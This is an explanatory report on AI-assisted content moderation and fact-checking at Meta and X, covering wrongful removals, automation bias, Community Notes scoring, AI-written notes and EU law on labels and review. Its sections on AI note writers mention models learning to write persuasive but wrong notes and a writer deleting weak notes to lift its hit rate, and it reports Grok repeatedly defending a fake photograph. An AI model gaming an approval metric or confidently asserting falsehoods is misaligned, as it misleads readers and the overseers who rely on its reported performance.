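In January 2025 Meta decided that it was removing too much content. Kaplan (2025) wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That estimate implies a precision between 80% and 90%. Even at 90%, each million removals would include 100,000 errors.

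Meta announced that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, instead of using software to look for them. It would also require much higher confidence from its software before removing a post, and in more cases several reviewers would have to agree. Meta had also begun using a large language model to give a second opinion on some posts.

A second opinion is more useful than a higher confidence threshold, provided the second reviewer or model makes different mistakes from the first. Two models trained on similar data may both mistake a news report about terrorism for support of it.

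According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, enforcement mistakes in the US fell by about 50% from the previous quarter. Part of that drop probably came from taking fewer enforcement actions. If a company removes half as many posts and the same share of removals is wrong, it makes half as many mistakes.

During 2026 Meta has replaced many of its reviewers with language models. The models had taken over about half of the requests that people used to review, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in June by Ifeng Technology (2026), a Chinese news site. Meta planned to cut human review further by the end of the year, by more than 90% for some kinds of content. People still usually handled appeals. Hutchinson (2026) also gave the 50% figure. The 90% figure applies only to review work on specific formats, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of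 content moderation with AI* (2026) made clear, so Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstated the plan.

In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that only "skeleton teams" were left. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Employees also said that the new systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users whose posts were wrongly removed found it harder to get help.

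Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both sides may be right, because Meta has given only an average, which is consistent with a large improvement in English and a decline in smaller languages. If people wrongly act on 100 posts in a test, the AI would wrongly act on 87, and those 87 could still include most of the posts in Kannada or Tagalog.

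### The removal of Modi's video

On 23 July 2026 Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, posted a selfie video promising action against exam paper leaks, which had caused a long student protest. *Meta restores PM Modi's Facebook video, says removal was an error* (IANS, 2026) reports that the video had millions of views by the early hours of 28 July, when Facebook briefly restricted it. Meta restored the video and apologised.

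India's government did not accept the explanation. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, called the removal "extremely disturbing" and asked for a detailed technical account, according to Open Magazine's *'Technical glitch' isn't enough* (2026). The ministry summoned Meta's executives, and a parliamentary committee asked for a record of each step in the removal and restoration, as Mehta (2026) reported in *'Cannot be dismissed as technical error'*. Much of what the press then published came from people who did not give their names:

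| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed the video in error | A Meta spokesperson | Yes |
| The cause was an "operational error" | Meta | Yes |
| Automated content filters had failed | Government sources, describing what Meta told them | No |
| Facebook was responding to an apparent legal request | Unidentified reports cited by IANS | No |
| Senior staff will review posts by prominent accounts in several layers | Sources describing a letter from Meta | No |
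| Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the removal | Government sources | No |
| Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised for it | Kaplan | Yes |

The claim about filters is in Mehta's *Centre Summons Meta Over Removal Of PM Modi's Facebook Post* (2026). Kaplan's statement is in Reuters' *Meta apologises to India for restricting PM Modi’s post* (2026), and the claim about Zuckerberg is in The Hitavada's *Zuckerberg apologises over removal of Modi’s FB post* (2026).

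"Operational error" could mean that a filter misread the video or that Facebook was acting on a legal request, and each explanation calls for a different safeguard. If a filter misread the video, a person could have stopped the removal by watching it first. If Facebook was acting on a legal request, a person may already have been involved, and the company needed to check the request more carefully.

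The video had been public for days, which is slightly odd timing for a filter but still possible, since systems recheck old posts, for example after user reports or when engineers change a rule. The case also shows a weakness in ranking posts by expected views. Most people who wanted to see the video probably already had, so the removal affected few views, yet it caused a political row. Platforms should therefore give any penalty against a head of government a high severity, however old the post.

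The promised safeguard is also known only second-hand. The New Indian Express' *PM Modi Facebook post removal* (2026) reported, citing sources who spoke to the news agency PTI, that posts by Modi and other prominent accounts would get extra oversight and several layers of review by senior officials. Meta did not answer PTI's questions. The plan sounds much like the list-based track of cross-check, which was already supposed to protect such accounts. If Modi was on a list, either the removal bypassed the extra review or the review failed, and adding another layer would help only if the review failed.

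In August, Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reported a broader problem described by officials, who were again unnamed. They said that Meta's software reacted to fixed keywords, and that Facebook had removed a government department's post about the extradition of "pro-Khalistan" fugitives, meaning supporters of a separate Sikh state, because it contained that term. The officials wanted a person involved in every such decision. Neither Meta nor the ministry commented.

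A reviewer who read the post would very probably have seen that the department opposed the fugitives. Involving a person in every decision, as the officials asked, is unrealistic at Meta's volume. But requiring human review before removing a government account's post would take very little time, because those accounts produce so few of the flagged posts.

### The No Kings account

On 17 October 2026, the No Kings coalition held thousands of protests against Donald Trump across the United States. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Instagram took the coalition's account offline. The account returned after roughly 90 minutes, but the coalition could not post again until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

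Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised that evening and said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently could trigger automated systems. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different explanation, quoted in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). He said Meta's engineers had found that the account was reading, not posting, at an unusual rate. A tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags, and its activity had risen about fourfold in bursts, which the security system treated as a sign of a bot.

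The revised explanation fits the group's objection better, since an account can read thousands of pages without posting anything. But Meta gave its first explanation before its engineers had finished investigating, and the change made people more suspicious. Meta would have done better to admit that it did not yet know the cause.

Security systems can't always wait for a person to review an account, because a hijacked account can do a lot of damage in minutes, but they can apply a smaller penalty. Instagram could have blocked or slowed the tool's requests, left the account visible, and asked a person to decide on any further action. It could also have given the account a higher severity on the day of the protests, since the date was public.

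Legum sees the suspension as part of a series of errors against Trump's critics. In September, Instagram disabled the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. In October, a Brazilian court ordered Meta to stop restricting President Lula's accounts; Meta blamed the restrictions on global technical faults. Meta denies political bias. These cases alone cannot establish whether it is biased, because someone could also list errors against Trump or Modi, including the one involving the photograph of the assassination attempt. Answering the question would require error rates for comparable accounts on each side, which Meta has not published.

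### How good people are at checking machines

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the machine's mistakes. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it among 27 radiologists, who rated breast scans alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

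These were doctors judging scans, and moderators may behave differently. But moderators usually have less training and less time, which should make the problem worse. If a company measures its reviewers by decisions per hour, a ten-minute speech takes as long to review as twenty posts at thirty seconds each, so reviewers have a strong incentive to read the summary and approve it.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. A person who checks the prime minister's translations, where one in every hundred has an error, is in much the same position. Supervisors can counter this by adding translations with known errors to the queue, which keeps reviewers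 alert and measures how many errors they catch.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination was worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

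| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people were better than the AI, they could tell when to overrule it, and the combination outperformed either alone, but they often overruled the AI wrongly when it was better. Spotting fake reviews is worryingly similar to what moderators do.

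People working with AI still did better on average than people alone, so the result doesn't support returning to unaided reviewers. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. More moderation tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews, where adding a person who has no extra knowledge makes decisions worse. A person still helps if they have knowledge the model lacks. For example, a Kannada speaker can check a weak translation, and a press officer knows whether the minister resigned. A contractor who reads no Arabic can't improve an Arabic translation by approving it.

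In a later study of what makes reviewers careless, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while paying for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Translation reviewers should therefore have a single button that withholds a doubtful translation, so that someone else can write a better one.

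Reviewers can also introduce errors. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes a share *w* of the right ones, the number of views that a check saves from error is

views saved = *V* × [*pc* − (1 − *p*)*w*]

For the prime minister's translation, *p* is 1% and *V* is 5 million. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct translations would prevent an expected 40,000 views of a wrong translation (5,000,000 × 0.008) but cause 49,500 (5,000,000 × 0.0099), a net increase of 9,500. Human review has the same base-rate problem here as the detector, because correct translations far outnumber wrong ones.

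The platform can fix this by making changes only when two reviewers independently agree. Together, the reviewers would catch 64% of errors and spoil one correct translation in 10,000, which would reduce views of wrong translations by about 31,500. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, much of that gain could disappear, since people defer to colleagues as well as to machines.

### Who gets the extra checks

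Ranking posts by views directs reviewers to the posts of people who already have power. After the removal of Modi's video, India's IT ministry sought "ring-fencing" of verified accounts, according to ANI's *MeitY Summons Meta Over PM Modi's Post Removal* (2026). Ordinary users get a form and can't summon executives as a minister can. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India between January and June 2026, 194 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Not all of those restrictions were mistakes, but there were too many to negotiate individually in a meeting with Kaplan.

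The objection is strong because errors on posts with few views add up. If 10 million ordinary posts get 200 views each and 1% have a wrong label, readers see false labels 20 million times. The prime minister's translation put an average of 50,000 views at risk. Ordinary posts together therefore matter far more, even though no single one deserves a place near the top of the queue.

A platform can't check every label, but it can check a random sample. At a minute each, 10,000 labels would take about 167 hours and turn up about 100 errors. If half had the same cause, such as one editing program's metadata, engineers could fix it and spare readers 10 million false labels. A platform should therefore set aside some reviewers for random samples and ordinary users' appeals, rather than assign them all to posts chosen by the ranking formula. Otherwise it will also miss its worst errors, because the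 people they affect have no press office to complain for them.

Another objection is that extra review shields officials who post falsehoods. Cross-check starts only after a first check has found a violation, so it can cancel a penalty but never add one. For protected accounts, this works like a higher threshold for penalties. Meta also exempts politicians' speech from fact-checking. An official can therefore have every label that might embarrass them carefully checked, while their own false claims stay up unlabeled.

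For accounts with millions of followers, a fairer system would have a reviewer check both the labels the software is about to add and the realistic pictures it has left unlabelled. The same formula would apply to both. For an unlabelled picture, *p* would be the chance that the missing label is an error. The probable fake that Israel's foreign minister shared during the war with Iran would then have been near the top of the queue. A platform can check its own words about officials without being lenient about what they post, and a correct translation of a minister's lie at least lets foreign readers see what the minister claimed.

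## Review by users: Community Notes and AI-written notes

A platform can also leave the checking to its users. On X, volunteers write Community Notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers decide which notes the public sees. The company doesn't need an employee who reads Kannada or follows Indian politics if enough volunteers do.

X started Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for some of its American users. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note of up to 280 characters, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X displays the note under the post if its score passes a threshold.

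### Why a popular note can fail

Birdwatch at first selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. A president's supporters could beat such a rule simply by turning up in large numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement, a model that predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* · *fₙ*

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The terms are:

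- μ, the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful
- *iᵤ*, how generous this rater is compared with others
- *iₙ*, how helpful raters find this note once the other terms have explained what they can
- *fᵤ* and *fₙ*, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, whose product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when they don't

The note's score is *iₙ*. The software has no data on which party each person supports. It sets all the values so that its predictions come close to the real ratings, and people who tend to rate alike get similar values of *fᵤ*. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice these values closely match political leaning.

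Suppose a president's post gets two notes, each with ten ratings, eight of them helpful. In this invented example, μ is 0.3, every *iᵤ* is 0, supporters have an *fᵤ* of 1 and opponents have −1:

| | Supporters who found it helpful | Opponents who found it helpful | *fₙ* | *iₙ* | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

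For note A, the model has to predict 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents, so 0.3 + *iₙ* + *fₙ* = 1 and 0.3 + *iₙ* − *fₙ* = 0. This gives *iₙ* = 0.2 and *fₙ* = 0.5, so viewpoint explains most of the note's popularity. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so viewpoint explains none of its popularity and *iₙ* is 0.5. If the threshold for *iₙ* is 0.40, only note B appears, although both notes have the same share of helpful ratings.

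The real model also penalises large values, and it penalises μ, *iᵤ* and *iₙ* five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible before raising the note's own score, *iₙ*.

In 2022 a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear, and a score of −0.08 or less marked it as not helpful. Anything in between needed more ratings. X later added a small margin, so that a note already on display stopped appearing only if its score fell below 0.39. X publishes its scoring code, which has become more complex, but the basic formula was still in use in 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a note effectively needed at least ten ratings to appear and at least five to be rejected.

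In the original tests, people who saw a note that the model had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw the post alone. But the model doesn't select a note that only one side supports, whether the note is true or false. If a minister's supporters reject every criticism, an accurate correction of the minister's post may never appear.

### How many notes appear, and when

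*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X publicly displayed 10.0% of them, but 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7% of all the notes stayed up. The share of notes that contributors rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

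Notes also arrive late. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median of 18.1 hours from when a post is published to when its note is displayed. If the rate of new views halves every 6 to 12 hours, only 12% to 35% of a post's views come after the note appears.

Notes are less likely to reach helpful status in languages with fewer notes. *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) found that an average of 10.9% of notes reached this status in languages with more than 1,000 notes, compared with 7.3% in those with 100 to 999. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes. Users are therefore least likely to correct posts in the languages that translation software also handles badly.

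The notes that do appear roughly halve reposts and about double the odds that the author deletes the post. Miller and colleagues also cite a study by Allen and colleagues, in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject, though, because good sources are much easier to find than they are for an hour-old video from a war.

No study seems to have measured notes on government accounts separately, so the nearest evidence concerns influential accounts and political posts. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that contributors often write notes on misleading posts from large accounts. However, it appears to be harder to get those notes displayed. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs studied 69,157 posts that users had asked X's chatbot about in *Asking Grok* (2026). At the same level of engagement, posts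 from accounts with more followers were less likely to get a helpful note, and political posts had about 29% lower odds of getting one than other posts.

*Request a Note* (2025) looked at posts for which users had requested a note. The odds of getting a note were 11.2% lower for posts from accounts with a blue check, and 18.5% lower for posts from business accounts, than for posts from unverified accounts.

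An influential account can also ask its followers to vote a note down. Columbia Journalism Review describes a conspiracy account, Shadow of Ezra, whose post about Jacqueline Kennedy got a helpful note within about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later the note lost its helpful status, though the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. The magazine's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another, and a governing party could make such appeals to far more followers.

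### Notes written by AI

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that language models should write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. Three of the authors worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that readers trust a note because of who approved it, not who drafted it, and that the ratings could also train the models to write better notes. They named four risks:

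- models may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong
- people may stop writing notes if models do most of the work
- notes may become bland and alike, because inoffensive wording passes most easily
- models may produce more notes than people can rate

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. The system works as follows:

1. X collects posts that users have doubted, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true.
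2. An AI writer, which anyone can build, researches a post and drafts a note. A new writer's latest 50 notes must pass automatic checks, for example for working links, before contributors see its work.
3. Contributors rate the note, which carries a notice that AI wrote it.
4. The same algorithm that scores human notes decides whether it appears.

Each writer's daily note limit depends on its "hit rate", the share of its recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they rejected. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500.

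X owns the largest AI writer, which uses versions of Grok. In June 2026 this Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that contributors found helpful, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. It achieved this partly by deleting its own weak notes, sometimes after only three ratings. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of helpful notes a day from all writers rose by 86%. These figures come from Miller and colleagues, who work for X, although the company publishes the underlying notes and ratings.

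In an independent test from November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker's AI writer posted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where platforms most need help.

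Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so they usually started later and their notes collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

The delay has since shrunk for writers with a good record, which get access to posts that fewer users have doubted. In June 2026, half of the posts in X's largest feed entered it within about three hours of being published, and a tenth within nine minutes. When both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

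The studies measure whether raters found a note helpful, not whether it was accurate, and a well-written falsehood with a plausible link could also score well. The 97% figure for vaccine notes predates AI writers, so it doesn't show whether AI notes are accurate. It is also unclear whether people are losing interest in writing notes. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and were satisfied, but some may have given up competing with it.

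The fourth risk, overloading the raters, is already happening. Arora and colleagues report that the number of submitted notes rose by 59% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%.

X's attempt to combine human and AI writing has suffered most from this shortage. In February 2026 it introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the rewriting did improve the notes, but few people took part:

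| Type of note | Share that became helpful | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.0% | 23 |
| AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

Each rewritten version also needed new ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who had rated the first version rated the second. Collaborative notes did extend coverage to more posts, since 76.5% of the posts that had one had no other note.

Reusing approved notes would reduce the number of ratings needed. X already does this for matching pictures and videos, and Arora and colleagues tested it for claims in text. They took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found at least 41% of them on Bluesky, a rival network. But when software chose which Bluesky posts should get an existing note, it was right only 72.6% of the time. At that rate, more than a quarter of the copied notes would be misplaced, the same problem as with copied fact-check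 labels. For example, a note correcting today's temperature might end up on a forecast for tomorrow.

### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta's notes work on the same principle. They can run to 500 characters and must include a link. Contributors can add them to posts by politicians, whom Meta exempts from fact-checking, but not to advertisements. A user who objects to a note on their post can ask for a review by different contributors, and the note stays up during the review. Meta also notifies some of the people who had reposted or commented on the post, so a correction can reach people who have already seen it.

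As of September 2026, Meta still published notes only in the United States and supported six languages. It was also testing notes in Latin America without publishing them. American contributors could write a note about an Indian minister's post, but people in India would not see it.

TikTok began introducing a similar feature, Footnotes, in the United States in 2025. There seem to be no public measurements of its speed or accuracy comparable to those for X.

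### Can a note correct the platform?

Both X and Meta attach notes to posts. Neither company's rules appear to let users attach a note to a label, a translation or a summary that the platform has produced, so contributors have to look for a way round:

| The platform's mistake | What a contributor can do |
|---|---|
| "AI info" on a genuine photograph | Write a note on the post itself |
| Wrong location on a profile | Write notes on posts that repeat the location |
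| False translation | Write a note on the original post |
| False summary of a trending topic | Write notes on the posts it used |
| False public reply by Grok | Write a note on the reply, since it is a post |

If X wrongly puts a "Made with AI" label on a ministry's genuine photograph, a contributor can get a correction displayed only by classifying the ministry's accurate post as potentially misleading. *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that contributors must classify a post as either potentially misleading or not misleading, and that notes of the second kind cannot get the status "helpful", which a note needs to be displayed. X stopped giving such notes any status in March 2022, because contributors often rated them unhelpful on the grounds that the post needed no note. Since late 2022 it has given them statuses again, but never "helpful". This makes sense for ordinary posts, where a notice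 saying "this is true" would mostly be clutter.

Meta has broader rules and invites notes on posts that are "potentially misleading or confusing". A note under Siddaramaiah's condolences could have explained that he was alive and the translation was wrong. But the note would still have looked like a correction of the chief minister, because notes appear under a user's post and the translation has no author's name.

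Platforms could fix this by letting users attach notes directly to automatic text. For translations, though, they would need to choose raters differently. Agreement between left and right is useful in political disputes, but it doesn't help in checking a Dhivehi translation if none of the raters reads Dhivehi. Platforms should count ratings only from people who have shown that they read both languages.

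Grok translates posts and summarises trending topics on X, and it also drafts many of the notes. If it misreads a post when translating or summarising it, it could misread the post the same way when drafting a note and miss the error. X could reserve notes about Grok's text for people and AI writers that use other models.

### Asking the chatbot

Instead of waiting for a note, many users reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer, typically in under three minutes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

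A chatbot's answer can make a fake more convincing. In September 2026 an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated. Grok repeatedly called it authentic and defended details such as the utensils in Elon Musk's hand, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). A user who asked Grok again would have got the same wrong answer with more detail to support it. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot said it had too little evidence. Gizmodo compared the picture with the Getty original and confirmed that it had been altered.

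Grok also made the most errors in the tests by Full Fact, where models sometimes failed even after the correct answer was online.

Chatbot checks look better over a large number of ordinary claims. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Renault and colleagues found no significant difference between that 64.0% and the rate at which the versions of Grok available to developers agreed with the fact-checkers. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's check made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew the check came from Grok, however, their reactions divided along party lines.

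These results are consistent with Full Fact's tests, which used false claims that were just beginning to spread. Indicator similarly says that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many claims, but that nobody should rely on it for a single fast-moving story or a picture from a war. Errors on official accounts often involve such stories or pictures.

The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data had 44 views, so a wrong reply normally misleads few people unless somebody shares a screenshot. Correct replies also reach few of the millions who saw the original post.

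Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok could cite existing Community Notes in its answers. This wouldn't help people who asked before a note existed, and in 85.7% of the cases where a post eventually got a helpful note, somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared. To reach those people, X would also need to post the note as a second reply to each of them.

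## What the law requires of labels, summaries and human review

Community Notes and extra checks for prominent accounts are company policies, which X and Meta can change more easily than they can avoid legal duties. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms treat users' posts, and its AI Act governs how companies disclose AI-made content. Neither law requires platforms to guarantee that a translation or summary is correct, so a person misdescribed in one usually has to rely on older law, such as defamation.

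### When a person must be involved

The DSA lets software remove a post or suspend an account without anyone looking at it first. A person has to be involved only if the user complains. The Act's text, as published by the Council of the EU, sets out this process:

1. The platform restricts a post or account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules.
2. It sends the user a statement of reasons, at the latest on the day the restriction begins. The statement must name the law or rule and explain what part software played.
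3. The user has at least six months to complain, free of charge.
4. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's answer to the complaint, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone.
5. A user who still disagrees can go to court or to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

A requirement to "supervise" is weak because a language model could still draft every answer and an employee could approve each one in seconds. People who check machines this way miss many errors.

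It is unclear whether a label triggers this process. Article 17 gives removal, disabled access and demotion as examples of restricted visibility, but does not mention labels. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, and the form described in the European Commission's *API and Schema* lists "Labelled content" as a visibility restriction. The form cannot extend the law, but it suggests that the Commission thinks a label can count, provided the platform added it because the post was illegal or broke a rule.

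The reason for the label therefore matters more than its wording. An "AI info" label on a photograph with AI metadata does not mean that anyone broke a rule, so a press office probably has no right to human review under the DSA. The office has a much better case for review if Facebook or Instagram stops recommending the photograph under December's rule on undeclared AI content, because that is a demotion for breaking the platform's rules. Article 17 does not normally cover translations, summaries or location labels, because they do not restrict the post.

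Platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements of reasons to the European Commission in 180 days, or roughly 21 million a day. On the form, platforms report whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision, but not whether the decision was right. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) cites an earlier study that found inconsistencies in the database caused by platforms reporting on themselves.

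Article 15 requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators and a possible error rate for automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which would show whether a system works well in English but badly in Maltese. They do not have to give separate figures for Kannada or Dhivehi, which are not official EU languages. The Act defines moderation as dealing with users' illegal or rule-breaking content, so a platform does not have to publish an error rate for its translations or summaries.

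The Act does not define an error either, and the definition can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose one removal in ten is a mistake, as in Kaplan's lower estimate for Meta. If only a fifth of the people affected appealed and won, a company that counted only successful appeals as errors would report a rate of 2%.

EU data protection law also lets a person demand that a company correct inaccurate personal data, which could include the wrong country on a profile or a false sentence in a summary. Only individuals have this right, so a minister could use it but a ministry could not.

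In December 2025 the EU also fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its blue check mark labels suggested that X had verified accounts when anyone could buy the mark. The case was about the design of the label on all accounts, so it does not show that a single wrong label would lead to a fine.

### When AI text needs a notice

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, which offer AI systems under their own name, to mark the systems' output in a way that software can detect. Deployers, which use AI systems for their own professional purposes, must visibly disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

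A platform that uses a model to write its own summaries is probably a deployer, and it is also a provider if it offers that model under its own name. Merely hosting users' AI-made posts does not make a platform a deployer.

A deployer can leave out the notice on public-interest text if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set a high standard for this exemption:

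- The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes checking facts.
- A spell-check, a review by another AI system or a quick approval does not count.
- Readers must be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.
- If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

X's false headline from April 2024, "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", would need a notice if X published it in the EU today, because it concerned a war and reached a large audience. Its length would not exempt it, since the guidelines exclude short texts only if they do not materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. The small print "Grok can make mistakes" may be enough for readers who open the summary. But the notice must be clear when someone first sees the text, so the headline in X's sidebar probably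 needs one too.

X could drop the notice if a knowledgeable editor checked the story and X took editorial responsibility for it. If Grok then made a substantive change, X would have to get the story reviewed again or restore the notice. This gives X a legal reason to lock a headline after an editor has approved it.

The guidelines treat a summary as a change of meaning that needs a machine-readable mark, but they list "AI-generated translations of text" among the minor alterations that do not need one. This assumes that a translation keeps the meaning, yet Grok's translation changed almost all of Modi's message to the Maldives. Because a provider cannot tell in advance which translations will be wrong, the exemption will probably cover inaccurate ones too.

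A platform that automatically translates a flood warning should probably include a visible notice that AI translated it. The guidelines list a translated article that a person has reviewed as an example of text that qualifies for the human-review exemption, which would make little sense if unreviewed translations never needed a notice. A holiday greeting may not concern the public interest, and so may not need a notice, but putting one on every translation would be easier than deciding which translations need it.

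The guidelines would also have helped the photographers who got "Made with AI" labels for tiny edits. The guidelines list removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens or sensor as standard editing, which providers do not have to mark. Providers must mark the removal of a person or object if it changes what the picture means. This rule is close to Partnership on AI's test of whether an edit is material.

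Article 50 covers where text came from, not whether it is true. A platform can therefore comply while publishing a false summary, as long as the summary carries a clear AI notice or a competent editor checked it, even if the editor missed the mistake.

### Dates, fines and the code of practice

The AI Act's disclosure rules are only months old. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 but did not delay the main duties in Article 50, according to The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy. Its longer delay was for high-risk systems, many of which now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

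| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 June | The Commission published the final code of practice on marking and labelling |
| 20 July | It approved the content of its guidelines |
| 2 August | Article 50 began to apply |
| 2 December | Extra time ended for providers to mark the output of systems already on the market before August |

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that the guidelines on Article 50 would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations. The guidelines are still not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

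A large company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion. Anyone affected can complain to the national authorities that enforce the Act.

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use its measures to show that they comply with the law, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

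By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266 signatories to the code. Meta and Google had signed the section for providers, which covers machine-readable marks and detection, but not the section for deployers, which covers visible notices on deepfakes and public-interest text. X and TikTok were not on the list. So none of the companies behind the five large platforms had signed the deployer section, which matters most for a trending summary, though the legal duty applies to them anyway.

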